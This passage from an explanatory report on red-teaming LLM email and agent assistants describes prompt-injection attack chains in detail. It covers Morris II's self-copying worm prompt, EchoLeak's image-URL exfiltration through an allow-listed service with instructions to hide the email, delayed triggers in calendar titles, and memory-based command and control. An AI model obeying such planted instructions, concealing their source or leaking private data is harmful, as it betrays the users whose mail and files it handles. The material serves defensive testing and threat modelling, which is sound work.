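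*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers on this problem. The second found the same gap in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent has planned its next action. The likeness to ordinary software is unusually close here because the flaw lies in the code around the model. The email assistant's developer can fix the flaw in the example above by saving a copy of the approved document and sending that. A browser agent can't stop someone else's website from changing, so it has to check the page again just before acting, which shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

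### Sixteen tests for the email assistant

Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together, such as a long thread in a rare language. If testers vary five factors with four levels each, testing every combination takes 4⁵ = 1,024 tests. Pairwise testing requires only that each level of a factor appears at least once with each level of every other factor. Any two factors have 16 combinations of levels, so the plan needs at least 16 tests, and here 16 are enough. Each test contains a harmless planted instruction in the place shown.

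| Test | Thread length | Language | Place of instruction | Owner's request | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One message | English | Subject | Summarise | Stranger |
| 2 | One message | German | Body | Draft a reply | Newsletter |
| 3 | One message | Hindi | Attachment | Forward a file | Customer |
| 4 | One message | Zulu | Invitation | Find a date | Colleague |
| 5 | Twenty messages | English | Body | Find a date | Customer |
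| 6 | Twenty messages | German | Subject | Forward a file | Colleague |
| 7 | Twenty messages | Hindi | Invitation | Draft a reply | Stranger |
| 8 | Twenty messages | Zulu | Attachment | Summarise | Newsletter |
| 9 | Just under the limit | English | Attachment | Draft a reply | Colleague |
| 10 | Just under the limit | German | Invitation | Summarise | Customer |
| 11 | Just under the limit | Hindi | Subject | Find a date | Newsletter |
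| 12 | Just under the limit | Zulu | Body | Forward a file | Stranger |
| 13 | Just over the limit | English | Invitation | Forward a file | Newsletter |
| 14 | Just over the limit | German | Attachment | Find a date | Stranger |
| 15 | Just over the limit | Hindi | Body | Summarise | Colleague |
| 16 | Just over the limit | Zulu | Subject | Draft a reply | Customer |

The limit here is the model's maximum context length. In the last four tests, the software has to drop part of the thread, so the testers must confirm that the planted instruction was still in the context. If the software dropped it, the assistant passed only because the model never received the attack.

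Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Five factors with four levels each have 640 possible triples, and these 16 tests cover 160 of them, or a quarter. Suppose the assistant obeys a planted instruction only when it is in a Zulu attachment and the owner wants to forward a file. Only test 8 has a Zulu attachment, and in that test the owner asks for a summary, so the plan misses the failure. The plan also misses anything the testers left out of the table, such as a fifth language or the number of times a word repeats. Random or guided search can explore some of the cases the plan misses.

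The usual argument for pairwise testing is that one or two conditions are enough to trigger most faults in ordinary software. This is much less certain for language models, where many small influences can add up, so testers should also test any larger combination that their threat model makes likely.

The method also assumes that a test containing a faulty pair always fails, but a model's answers vary, so testers have to repeat each test. If a pair causes a failure 30% of the time, ten runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. Running each test ten times takes 160 runs, still far fewer than 1,024. When a test fails, any of its ten pairs could be responsible, so testers change one factor at a time and repeat the runs until they find which conditions matter.

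### Which edge cases belong in a red-team exercise

An edge case belongs in a red-team exercise if the attacker in the threat model can produce it or make it more likely. Repeated words, rare tokens, invented dialogues, rare languages and decoy puzzles are only text, so anyone who can write to the assistant can supply them. Exploiting a gap between checking data and using it also requires the ability to change the data. For files in a shared folder, that limits the attack to people with access, such as the owner's collaborators.

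Producing an edge case doesn't always benefit the attacker. A user who asks a model to repeat a word sees any training data it leaks in response. If a stranger emails the same request to someone's assistant, the leaked text goes to the assistant's owner, and the stranger gains nothing unless the assistant also sends it out. A decoy puzzle, however, costs the company money no matter who reads the reply.

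Other edge cases arise only by chance. The mail server might fail after sending a message but before confirming it, so the assistant sends the message twice. Two colleagues might edit the same document at the wrong moment. If no attacker in the threat model can cause these events, they belong in ordinary reliability testing. They still matter to customers, because a fault that affects one summary in 100,000 will occur about ten times a day in a product that writes a million summaries daily.

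Which group a case belongs to can depend on the threat model. A thread usually outgrows the context window by accident, but an outsider can cause this on purpose by sending long replies.

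## Attack chains across several stages

Breaking into a company's network usually takes several steps. An intruder might research the staff, send one of them an infected attachment, use that person's computer to reach others, and finally copy the files they want. In 2011, the defence company Lockheed Martin used the military term "kill chain" to describe this kind of sequence. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a defender can stop the attack at any step. If the mail filter misses the attachment, the company can still prevent the theft by limiting what one employee's computer can reach.

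Brodt and colleagues propose a seven-stage chain for attacks on applications built around language models. They call these attacks "promptware", meaning malware in the form of prompts.

### The seven stages

The last column of this table counts how many of the 36 cases they reviewed included each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What it needs | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | A source the attacker can write to, such as a mailbox | 36 |
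| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its training or instructions | Text in the context | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what data and tools it has | A model that follows the text | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | A place to stay, such as stored mail or the model's memory | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new orders | Persistence and internet access | 2 |
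| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other tools, apps or people | Permissions or a channel that connects them | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, spends money or causes other harm | Data or tools that serve the goal | 36 |

An attacker can reach the goal through entry alone, as with the planted email that asks for the owner's meeting notes. If the model would normally refuse the request, the attacker also needs the second stage, which is privilege escalation only in a loose sense.

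Ordinary intruders do their reconnaissance first, to find a way in. Someone who plants text on a web page may not know which application will read it. Once the text is in the context, it can get the model to look for files, tools and places to store instructions, and to choose the next step based on what it finds. This reconnaissance can't begin until the model follows the planted text. An attacker who already knows the target can write the later steps in advance, which helps explain why only one case included reconnaissance.

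An injected instruction can persist in two ways. A planted email stays in the mailbox but takes effect again only when the application retrieves it. An instruction saved in the model's long-term memory is worse, because the application adds the memory to every later conversation. In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used ChatGPT's memory for command and control. The saved instruction made ChatGPT repeatedly check a web page for new orders, so the attacker could change its behaviour without another injection.

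Lateral movement can stay on one device, as when an assistant opens another app, or reach other people through messages the assistant writes. In the second case, one successful injection can compromise many systems.

### Who carried out the 36 attacks

The cases date from February 2023 to January 2026. The paper's table of cases shows 22 with four or more stages, but its abstract gives the number as at least 21 and its introduction as at least 15. Fifteen is the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 13 of the 17 from 2025 and two of the four from January 2026. No case had more than five stages.

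This growth mostly reflects what researchers have demonstrated. Judging by the sources that Brodt and colleagues cite, 35 of the 36 cases were demonstrations or tests by researchers, security companies or journalists. The other was Freysa, the public game in which a player talked an agent into handing over its money. The reference for one of the tests, a newspaper's trial of ChatGPT's search tool, also mentions a cryptocurrency theft but gives no details. The paper also gives an AI trading agent's loss of about 55 ether as an example of financial harm, but another news report in its reference list attributes the loss to unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard.

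Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, so the shares don't represent all attacks. Products also gained memory and tools over these years, which gave researchers more stages to demonstrate.

### Morris II, a worm in a laboratory

A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one from text and named it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They tested it on an email assistant they had built, using real emails from the energy company Enron. When a user writes a message, the assistant searches stored mail for related messages and adds them to its context.

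The attack begins when an email containing the worm arrives and the assistant stores it. Later, the user drafts a message on a related subject, and the assistant retrieves the email. A role-play in the email gets the model to follow the other instructions, which make it copy the worm into the draft and add private details from other emails. If the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores the worm in turn. In a slightly simplified form, the definition of a self-replicating prompt w is:

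G(a ‖ w ‖ b) → a′ ‖ w ‖ p ‖ b′

G is the model, p is the private data, and a, b, a′ and b′ are ordinary text. The symbol ‖ joins pieces of text. Because G reproduces w unchanged, one assistant's output can infect the next.

Cohen and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on the mailboxes of 20 employees, with the worm already in each mailbox. They measured how often the assistant retrieved the worm, how often the model copied it and how often the model included private data, then multiplied the three rates. With 20 emails in the context, the combined rate was about 20% for replies and for drafts that the model expanded. It was lower for messages the model wrote from a subject line alone, because the assistant retrieved the worm less often. In another test, where the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found the worm 77.1% of the time when the worm's email opened with a paragraph about Enron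 and 19.5% of the time when it opened with friendly greetings.

They also passed the worm along a chain of 20 mailboxes, this time making sure the assistant always retrieved it. The worm both copied itself and collected data more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the success rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context.

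Cohen and colleagues conclude from the 20% figure that the worm would reach a new assistant about once every five emails. This assumes that users send drafts containing a visible block of strange text and that the recipients have similar assistants. The worm also couldn't control who received the message. The private data went to the user's correspondents and never to the attacker, so the leak could embarrass people but wouldn't have helped a thief.

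The copying makes this worm relatively easy to detect. A guardrail that compared each draft with the emails in the context caught every worm in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts. It did less well on a different set of emails, and Cohen and colleagues did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The security company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, an attack that worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read a user's email and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack, which needed a single email from a stranger and no click from the user.

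The email was worded as a request to its human recipient, which got it past a classifier for prompt injections. It then stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it to answer a question from the user. Copilot put the stranger's email in the same context as internal documents, which Brodt and colleagues count as privilege escalation. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no hint of where the instruction had come from.

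Getting the data out took several more steps. Copilot could not send mail by itself, so the email made Copilot put private data into a web address in its answer. A filter removed outside links but missed one way of writing them. The user would have had to click a link, so the attack disguised the address as the location of an image, which the user's software loads automatically. A browser policy blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, and the attack sent the data out through that service.

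Two of the three safeguards that failed, the link filter and the browser policy, were ordinary code, not models. A better-trained model might have ignored the email, but removing the Teams service from the approved list would have stopped the automatic leak whatever the model did.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and reported no known use against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5. Evidently, raters using standard severity scores can disagree about attacks of this kind.

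### A calendar invitation that starts a video call

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini-powered assistants, including Google Assistant, through the titles of calendar invitations. They used only their own accounts. In one demonstration, a user asked only about upcoming meetings, and the phone joined a Zoom call and streamed video of the user.

Depending on the user's settings, an invitation can appear in the calendar before the user accepts it. When the user asks about the week's meetings, a main model calls a calendar agent, which reads the titles. Google designed the system so that one agent could not start another. But the calendar agent returns its output to the main model, so the planted title reached a model that can start any agent.

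The title contained an instruction for the main model to wait until the user typed something ordinary, such as "thanks", before acting. Brodt and colleagues explain that this delay gets around designs that fix a plan before the model reads outside data. The plan for the first message contains no video call, but the user's thanks starts a new round, and the planted title is still in the context when the model chooses its next action.

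In this chain, the invitation was the entry point, and the calendar kept the invitation available for later sessions. The delayed trigger counts as privilege escalation, and opening Zoom counts as lateral movement. The same method also opened windows, switched on a boiler and leaked meeting titles.

Nassi and colleagues describe 14 attack scenarios, but they don't demonstrate all of them, and the worm is one they only argue for. They rate ten as high risk or worse, and estimate that none would exceed medium risk with a combination of defences in place. These ratings are judgements about how much skill, equipment and time an attacker would need, so the lower ones still need testing. Before the paper came out, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and new classifiers.

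### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together allow data theft: the application reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside world. The attacker needs all three, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, the private data is what gets stolen, and the outside connection is used to send it out.

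The email assistant meets all three conditions whenever it can read new mail, search old mail and send messages. Permanently removing one of these abilities would disable a main feature, but the developer can remove one for a particular task. For example, summarizing mail doesn't require the sending tool, so the application can withhold it until the owner asks to send something. The application should also display summaries as plain text, because EchoLeak used an image to leak data.

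Some of these channels are hard to detect. ShadowLeak, another case in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker's website. The request came from the service's own computers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have shown it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

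Damianakis and Psounis describe a working assumption among practitioners that an agent combining the three conditions is unsafe however its model behaves. This rule is sensible for data theft but doesn't cover other harm. Opening a window or deleting a meeting requires neither private data nor a way to send it. The third condition also needs care, because Morris II could send data out but not to the attacker.

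### Injections on the open web and the events of 2026

In April 2026, Google published a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases. Because a simple search like this mostly finds articles about prompt injection, they then had Gemini judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and they checked the results by hand.

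Many of the real injections were pranks, advice to AI assistants on how to summarise a site, or hidden advertising for a business. One was meant to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few were meant to steal data, and others to delete files, but these were crude. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives the rise only as a percentage, so it could represent few pages. The other scan of the web, which found about one injection per 100,000 addresses, also suggests that they are rare. But Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and a scan of public pages can't measure the injections that arrive in private mailboxes, which matter most for an email assistant.

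Researchers continued to find new attack routes in 2026. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes an attack on ChatGPT that combined persistence with worm-like spread. OpenAI had patched the vulnerability on 16 December 2025. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July, one of them through poisoned memory. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools to use against AI agents.

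On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models were vulnerable to self-replicating prompt injections. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) gives the details. OpenAI had been training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and had given GPT-Red the added goal of making a model repeat an injection in its output. In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a trainer's assistant. Hidden text in the email changed the language of the reply and made the agent quote the whole message, so the reply also contained the injection. In a harder example, an injection led GPT-5.5 away from the user's task through a series of apparently relevant Slack messages, until the model forwarded the injection to colleagues.

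These examples go further than Morris II in that the vulnerable models were recent ones from a leading developer and worked with realistic tools. OpenAI saw no sign of such attacks outside training. It is responding by training future models against them, but Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, notes that outside commentators also want companies to limit which agents can write and send.

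### How well the malware comparison fits

The comparison is useful mainly because it directs attention beyond the first step. Brodt and colleagues reviewed the available defences and found that most work had gone into the first two stages. They counted three kinds of defence against command and control, three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. In a later essay, they advise developers to assume that an injection will get in and to break the chain afterwards. Google seems to have reached a similar view. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

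The stage names make the cases look more alike than they are. "Privilege escalation" covers a role-play in Morris II, a mixture of documents in EchoLeak and a delayed trigger in the calendar attack. "Lateral movement" covers both a message that copies itself to other people and an assistant that opens an app on the same phone. A guardrail that detects copied text might stop the message but would not stop the assistant from opening the app.

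Many stages are also optional. Of the 36 cases, 19 had no persistence and 25 had no lateral movement, so blocking either stage would not have prevented the attacks that skipped it. A defender can break the chain only at a stage the attack needs. Only entry and the final action occurred in every case, and since nobody can reliably prevent entry, limiting the final action deserves the most effort.

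Brodt and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". Damianakis and Psounis found more than a dozen competing ways to classify these attacks, and prefer to sort attacks by how the attacker builds the text. Their approach is more useful for writing a varied set of attacks, while the chain is better for deciding where to put defences.

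### Tests that begin after entry

If every test of the email assistant begins with an email from outside, a good guardrail will block most of those emails, and the testers will learn little about the defences behind it. Some tests should therefore start with the guardrail switched off and a harmless planted instruction already in the context. If the model ignores the instruction, the testers can bypass the model and send the attacker's tool call themselves, as in the test of mailbox permissions.

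To test memory, the testers have the assistant read the planted email, then end the session, delete the email and start a new session. If the instruction still has an effect, the assistant has saved it somewhere, perhaps in a note or an old summary. In a second version, the testers leave the email in place and measure how often everyday requests retrieve it. Some conversations should continue for several turns after the assistant reads the email, with ordinary replies such as "thanks", because a test that ends with the first answer would miss a delayed trigger.

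Tests of tool permissions should record attempted calls as well as completed ones. If the assistant tries to send a message while writing a summary and the application blocks it, the permission check worked but the model failed. The developer needs to know both, since a later update might add a tool without the same check.

To test outgoing channels, the testers put a unique fake record, known as a canary token, in the mailbox and watch for it on a server they control. They should try every way the assistant can cause data to leave, including mail, links, images, calendar invitations and web requests. They also need the application's server logs, because some requests never pass through the owner's computer. To test for self-replication, they can connect two test mailboxes that are sealed off from real ones and check whether the planted text reaches the second.

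Multiplying these separate results does not always give the risk of the whole chain. Suppose the guardrail misses 10% of planted emails, and the model obeys 20% of all planted emails when the guardrail is off. The product is 2%. But if the model obeys half of the emails that the guardrail misses, perhaps because polite, businesslike wording works on both, the true figure is 5%. Testers should therefore measure each step on the attacks that passed the previous one, and run some attacks from the first email to the last outgoing message.

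## Deciding what to test: attackers, catalogues and coverage

Testers of the email assistant can choose from planted emails, long conversations, altered text, edge cases and multi-stage attacks, but they won't have time to try every combination. Cyber red teams narrow the choice by asking who would attack the system and what that person could do. They also check their plans against public catalogues of known attacks.

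### What each kind of red team reports

Sinha and colleagues used data from an earlier review to compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming by the stages of an exercise each paper described. In the pre-engagement stage, the team and the system's owner agree on goals and limits. During scanning, the team finds the computers, programs and connections in the system. During vulnerability analysis, it identifies weaknesses that look exploitable, and it then tries to exploit them.

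All 99 AI papers described exploiting an AI component, but none reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more stages, but none described exploiting an AI component.

Research papers are an imperfect record of what working teams do. Many AI papers present a new attack that researchers tried on models in their own lab, with no client to agree terms with and no network to scan. A company's internal team may go through every stage and publish nothing. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the two groups of researchers work separately than that professional testers skip these steps. The separation still matters to anyone who learns the job from these papers, because they might never check the email assistant's mail server if they copied the AI papers, or never send the assistant a planted email if they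 copied the cyber papers.

### A branch of cyber red teaming, or a separate field?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming. Their main reason is that most AI products are one or more models inside a lot of ordinary software, and serious flaws tend to involve both. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. In the email assistant, reading strangers' mail and sending messages are each fairly harmless, but together they let a stranger send mail in the owner's name. A system can also be secure despite an unreliable part if the right controls surround it.

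Their other reason is that extending cyber red teaming should take less work than starting again. Cyber red teams already have written rules for exercises, methods of threat modelling, procedures for reporting flaws, and well-maintained tools such as Metasploit, which collects many exploits in one program. Most open tools for AI red teaming are research code without regular maintenance, and they mostly leave out the software around the model. Cyber red teaming has also already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

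Opponents reply that AI systems are fundamentally different from ordinary software. Some want separate centres for handling reports of AI flaws and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They fear that following cybersecurity practice would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

Sinha and colleagues answer that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers take the easiest path. This goes too far. How attackers behave is a good reason for one team to examine the whole system, but a flaw in a model may still need its own tests and repairs, as the comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection showed. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this when they advise cyber teams to consult psychologists about harm to users' mental health, and chemists or virologists about weapons.

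Some failures involve no attacker. A chatbot may give dangerous advice to a distressed person who sincerely wants help, and a threat model that starts with an adversary won't lead testers to that case. Cyber red teaming suits the email assistant well, because the worst things it could do are theft and fraud, but it is less suited to a chatbot designed for companionship.

Two other critiques question what AI red teaming is for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by five researchers led by Michael Feffer, found that exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results, and that the stated purpose was often vague. Customers therefore learn very little when a company announces only that it has "red-teamed" its assistant. The researchers, three of whom also worked on the Sinha paper, accepted that red teaming can be useful, but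 warned that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

Subhabrata Majumdar and colleagues argued in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to a search for flaws in models. They proposed also examining the whole system throughout its development, including how people use it. They would agree with Sinha and colleagues that testing only the model is too narrow, but their alternative goes beyond imitating attackers. It would include questions that no attack can answer, such as whether the email assistant needs permission to send mail at all.

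### Two attackers on the email assistant

Sinha and colleagues recommend writing down a specific threat model and keeping to it. Critics they cite complain that jailbreak researchers often leave the threat model unstated. Researchers may report a small rise in attack success rate without asking what the attacker gains, or whether a web search would have produced the same information.

A threat model can change almost every part of a test plan. For example, an outsider who can only send mail to the owner may require different tests from a user who has an account on the assistant at work.

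| | Outsider who can only send mail | User with an account |
|---|---|---|
| Where their text enters | Fetched data | The user's message, and fetched data if they email themselves |
| What they see | Usually nothing, unless the assistant replies to them | Every answer, and perhaps error messages |
| What they might want | The owner's private mail, or a payment request sent in the owner's name | A colleague's mail, the system prompt, or answers the model should refuse |
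| How they can adjust | By sending another email, without knowing why the last one failed | After every answer, at little cost |
| What to test first | Planted emails, delayed triggers, and every way data can leave | Access to other mailboxes, claimed roles, and long conversations |

The same behaviour can be harmless with one attacker and serious with the other. The assistant is doing its job when it shows a confidential message to the mailbox's owner, but it leaks private data if it puts that message in a reply to the outsider. If it reveals its system prompt on the owner's screen, only the owner learns from it.

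The threat model also determines what feedback the testers may use. Someone testing as the outsider shouldn't read the assistant's logs after each failed email to improve the next, because a real outsider couldn't. If the assistant is on sale to the public, however, the outsider can buy an account, set up a mailbox and practise on it until an email works. The testers should then develop their attacks while seeing all the assistant's answers, and send the finished emails to a different test mailbox without any feedback.

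Some attackers fall between these two, such as a colleague with an account, who can send mail to the owner and may be able to edit shared documents. The guardrail may also check internal mail less strictly. Including this attacker adds one column to the table but could add many tests. Sinha and colleagues suggest basing such profiles on reports of real attacks and on the system's own records, updating them often, and weighing the harm of each attack against its likelihood. For language models, likelihood is harder to estimate than harm because reports of real attacks are still scarce.

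### Attackers who take the easiest route

In 2023, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals mostly defeat machine-learning systems with simple tricks. Gradients are the calculations that guide many computer searches for adversarial inputs. In one of their cases, a machine-learning detector looked for web pages that copied the designs of well-known companies to steal passwords. Attackers got past it with methods such as blurring or cropping a logo, which require no knowledge of the model.

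Microsoft's red team similarly reported in its January 2025 review, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones and that some of the flaws had little to do with AI. One such flaw, which a team testing only the model's answers would have missed, was in an application that used AI to process videos. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, so an attacker could upload a crafted video and make the company's server send requests to internal systems.

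The outsider's easiest attack on the email assistant might be to send its owner an ordinary fraudulent email asking for a password. The user's might be to change the mailbox number in a request to the server. Both belong near the top of the test plan, though neither requires persuading a model. If changing the mailbox number works, the company would learn little about its most urgent problem from a month of testing subtle jailbreaks.

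The easiest route can change, though. Once a company fixes the mailbox numbers and gives staff login methods that resist fraud, a planted email may become the easiest attack left. Automation also makes complicated attacks easier, since people can run a published search method without understanding it. Sinha and colleagues therefore leave room for speculative threat models, provided that testers ground them in reality and imitate them accurately.

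### Four catalogues and one planted email

A threat model may overlook a method that nobody on the team has heard of. Catalogues help with this, but they sort different things.

MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of what intruders do in real computer networks. It groups their methods, called techniques, under the aims they serve, called tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes version 20, released on 13 October, which lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques for company networks. The whole catalogue covers 182 groups of attackers and 61 campaigns, which lets a red team imitate a particular group. Version 20 added AI-focused techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems.

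MITRE (2023) modelled ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, on ATT&CK and meant the two to complement each other. ATLAS also accepts realistic demonstrations by red teams, so an entry doesn't necessarily mean that criminals use the method. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones, which should help with this problem. It also reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents, and a move to monthly releases.

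The catalogue is growing so fast that any count soon goes out of date. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for November 2025. EC-Council, a security training company, gives a later figure of 170, which probably includes sub-techniques. Testers should therefore state in the test plan which release they used.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranking of risks, read mainly by application developers. According to SC Media, the August 2026 edition puts prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs. The other seven are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (text stored as numbers for searching), and improper output handling. OWASP (2025) published a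 separate Top 10 for applications built around agents.

NIST's taxonomy, last revised in March 2025, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker can control.

Take the email that tells the assistant to send the owner's meeting notes to a stranger. It has a place in all four catalogues:

| Catalogue | What it sorts | Where the planted email belongs |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Intruders' methods, by the aim they serve | Phishing for the delivery and email collection for the theft, though neither fits well |
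| ATLAS | Methods of attacking AI systems, by the aim they serve | Indirect prompt injection, then data theft through an agent's tool |
| OWASP Top 10 | Risks to an application, by priority | Prompt injection as the attack, information disclosure as the harm, and excessive agency as the design fault |
| NIST taxonomy | Attackers' aims and abilities | Indirect prompt injection by someone who controls text the system will read and wants private information |

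ATT&CK fits poorly because its phishing techniques usually involve deceiving a person, and its email collection techniques usually assume that an intruder is already in the system. However, ATT&CK is starting to cover attacks on language models. A comparison of versions 18 and 19 by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense includes an entry on invisible Unicode characters that mentions prompt injections hidden in emails. ATLAS has a closer match. The security company Zenity, which helped write the ATLAS entries on agents, describes a technique in which an attacker uses an agent's own tools to extract data, for example by sending an email.

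ATLAS is the most direct source of attacks for testers to try, and NIST's categories are useful for checking that the threat model is complete. A list of attacks can leave out design faults, such as what OWASP calls excessive agency. An assistant that can send any file to any address has this fault even before an attacker finds it.

OWASP's ranking doesn't show how often each kind of attack happens. Cyber Security News reports that a vote by practitioners counted for about 75% of the 2026 ranking and recorded incidents for about 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first although relatively few recorded incidents involved it.

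The voters may be right, since a successful injection can leave no obvious trace and companies have little reason to publicise one. But a tester who needs evidence of past harm will find more of it for excessive agency. In a comment published by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity called excessive agency the risk for which expert judgement and the incident record match most clearly.

### PIAtlas and the construction of an attack

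All four catalogues would put thousands of different planted emails under the same heading. To choose which emails to use, testers need to know how the text of an attack works. PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis released in October 2026, sorts prompt injections only by how their text works, regardless of what the attacker wants or how the text arrives.

They started from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction in its context. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs any reason to comply, judges the request in its situation, and chooses a form of response. An attacker can interfere at each step without changing the request, which gives six classes of attack. The middle column shows each class applied to the request for meeting notes.

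| Class | What the planted email might do | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Present the request as one more step in the owner's task | Training that ranks instructions by source |
| Structural spoofing | Imitate the format of a system message | Marking data or keeping it separate |
| Obfuscation | Put the request in code or another language | Decoding and normalising text |
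| Social engineering | Claim that the owner's manager has approved it | Checking authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | Make the request part of a game or story | Limits on roles the model may adopt |
| Output coercion | Forbid the assistant to ask for confirmation | Checks on the model's output |

The classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. One email can belong to several classes, and small differences can change how it is classified. A false claim to be an administrator is social engineering if the attacker writes it in a sentence, but structural spoofing if the attacker uses a forged label. The distinction is useful because removing forged labels would stop only the second.

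Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled 8,663 of them. The labelled set consists of the 4,663 benchmark templates, most of which they found to combine attack classes, and a random sample of 4,000 instructions from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and adapted to its defences.

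Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of labels scored 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Damianakis was the only human labeller and had helped to devise the classes, so the scores show that the model applied them as intended, but not that independent people would agree.

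The labels show how little some benchmarks cover. This table gives the percentage of templates from each source that use each class:

| Source | Templates | Instruction | Spoofing | Obfuscation | Social | Scenario | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
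| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

Researchers used AgentDojo to test spotlighting, Meta-SecAlign and CaMeL, among other defences. None of AgentDojo's 36 templates uses scenario framing or output coercion, so a good score on its fixed attacks gives no direct evidence of how a defence handles either. Agent Security Bench has far more templates but covers only two classes. These gaps matter more for a defence that has to recognise or resist planted text than for a design such as CaMeL, which restricts what any such text can do.

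People in the competition used obfuscation, structural spoofing and social engineering much more often than the benchmarks do. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that adaptive attackers favour methods that benchmarks neglect. The data support this only as a claim about what attackers try, because the sample included failed attempts, and only about 2% of the distinct entries in LLMail-Inject and another competition achieved their goal. The defences probably also shaped the attacks, since they included classifiers that looked for injections, which gave people a reason to disguise their text. Someone attacking an assistant without a filter might not disguise theirs.

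Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed real-world attacks from 2024 to 2026 and found instruction manipulation in all of them, but obfuscation in only one, or two if documented variants count. None involved more than three classes. The clever part was often the delivery, such as a hidden comment on a web page or an image address that carried data out. PIAtlas deliberately excludes delivery. Thirteen cases are too few to set priorities, but they suggest testers should vary the delivery at least as much as the wording.

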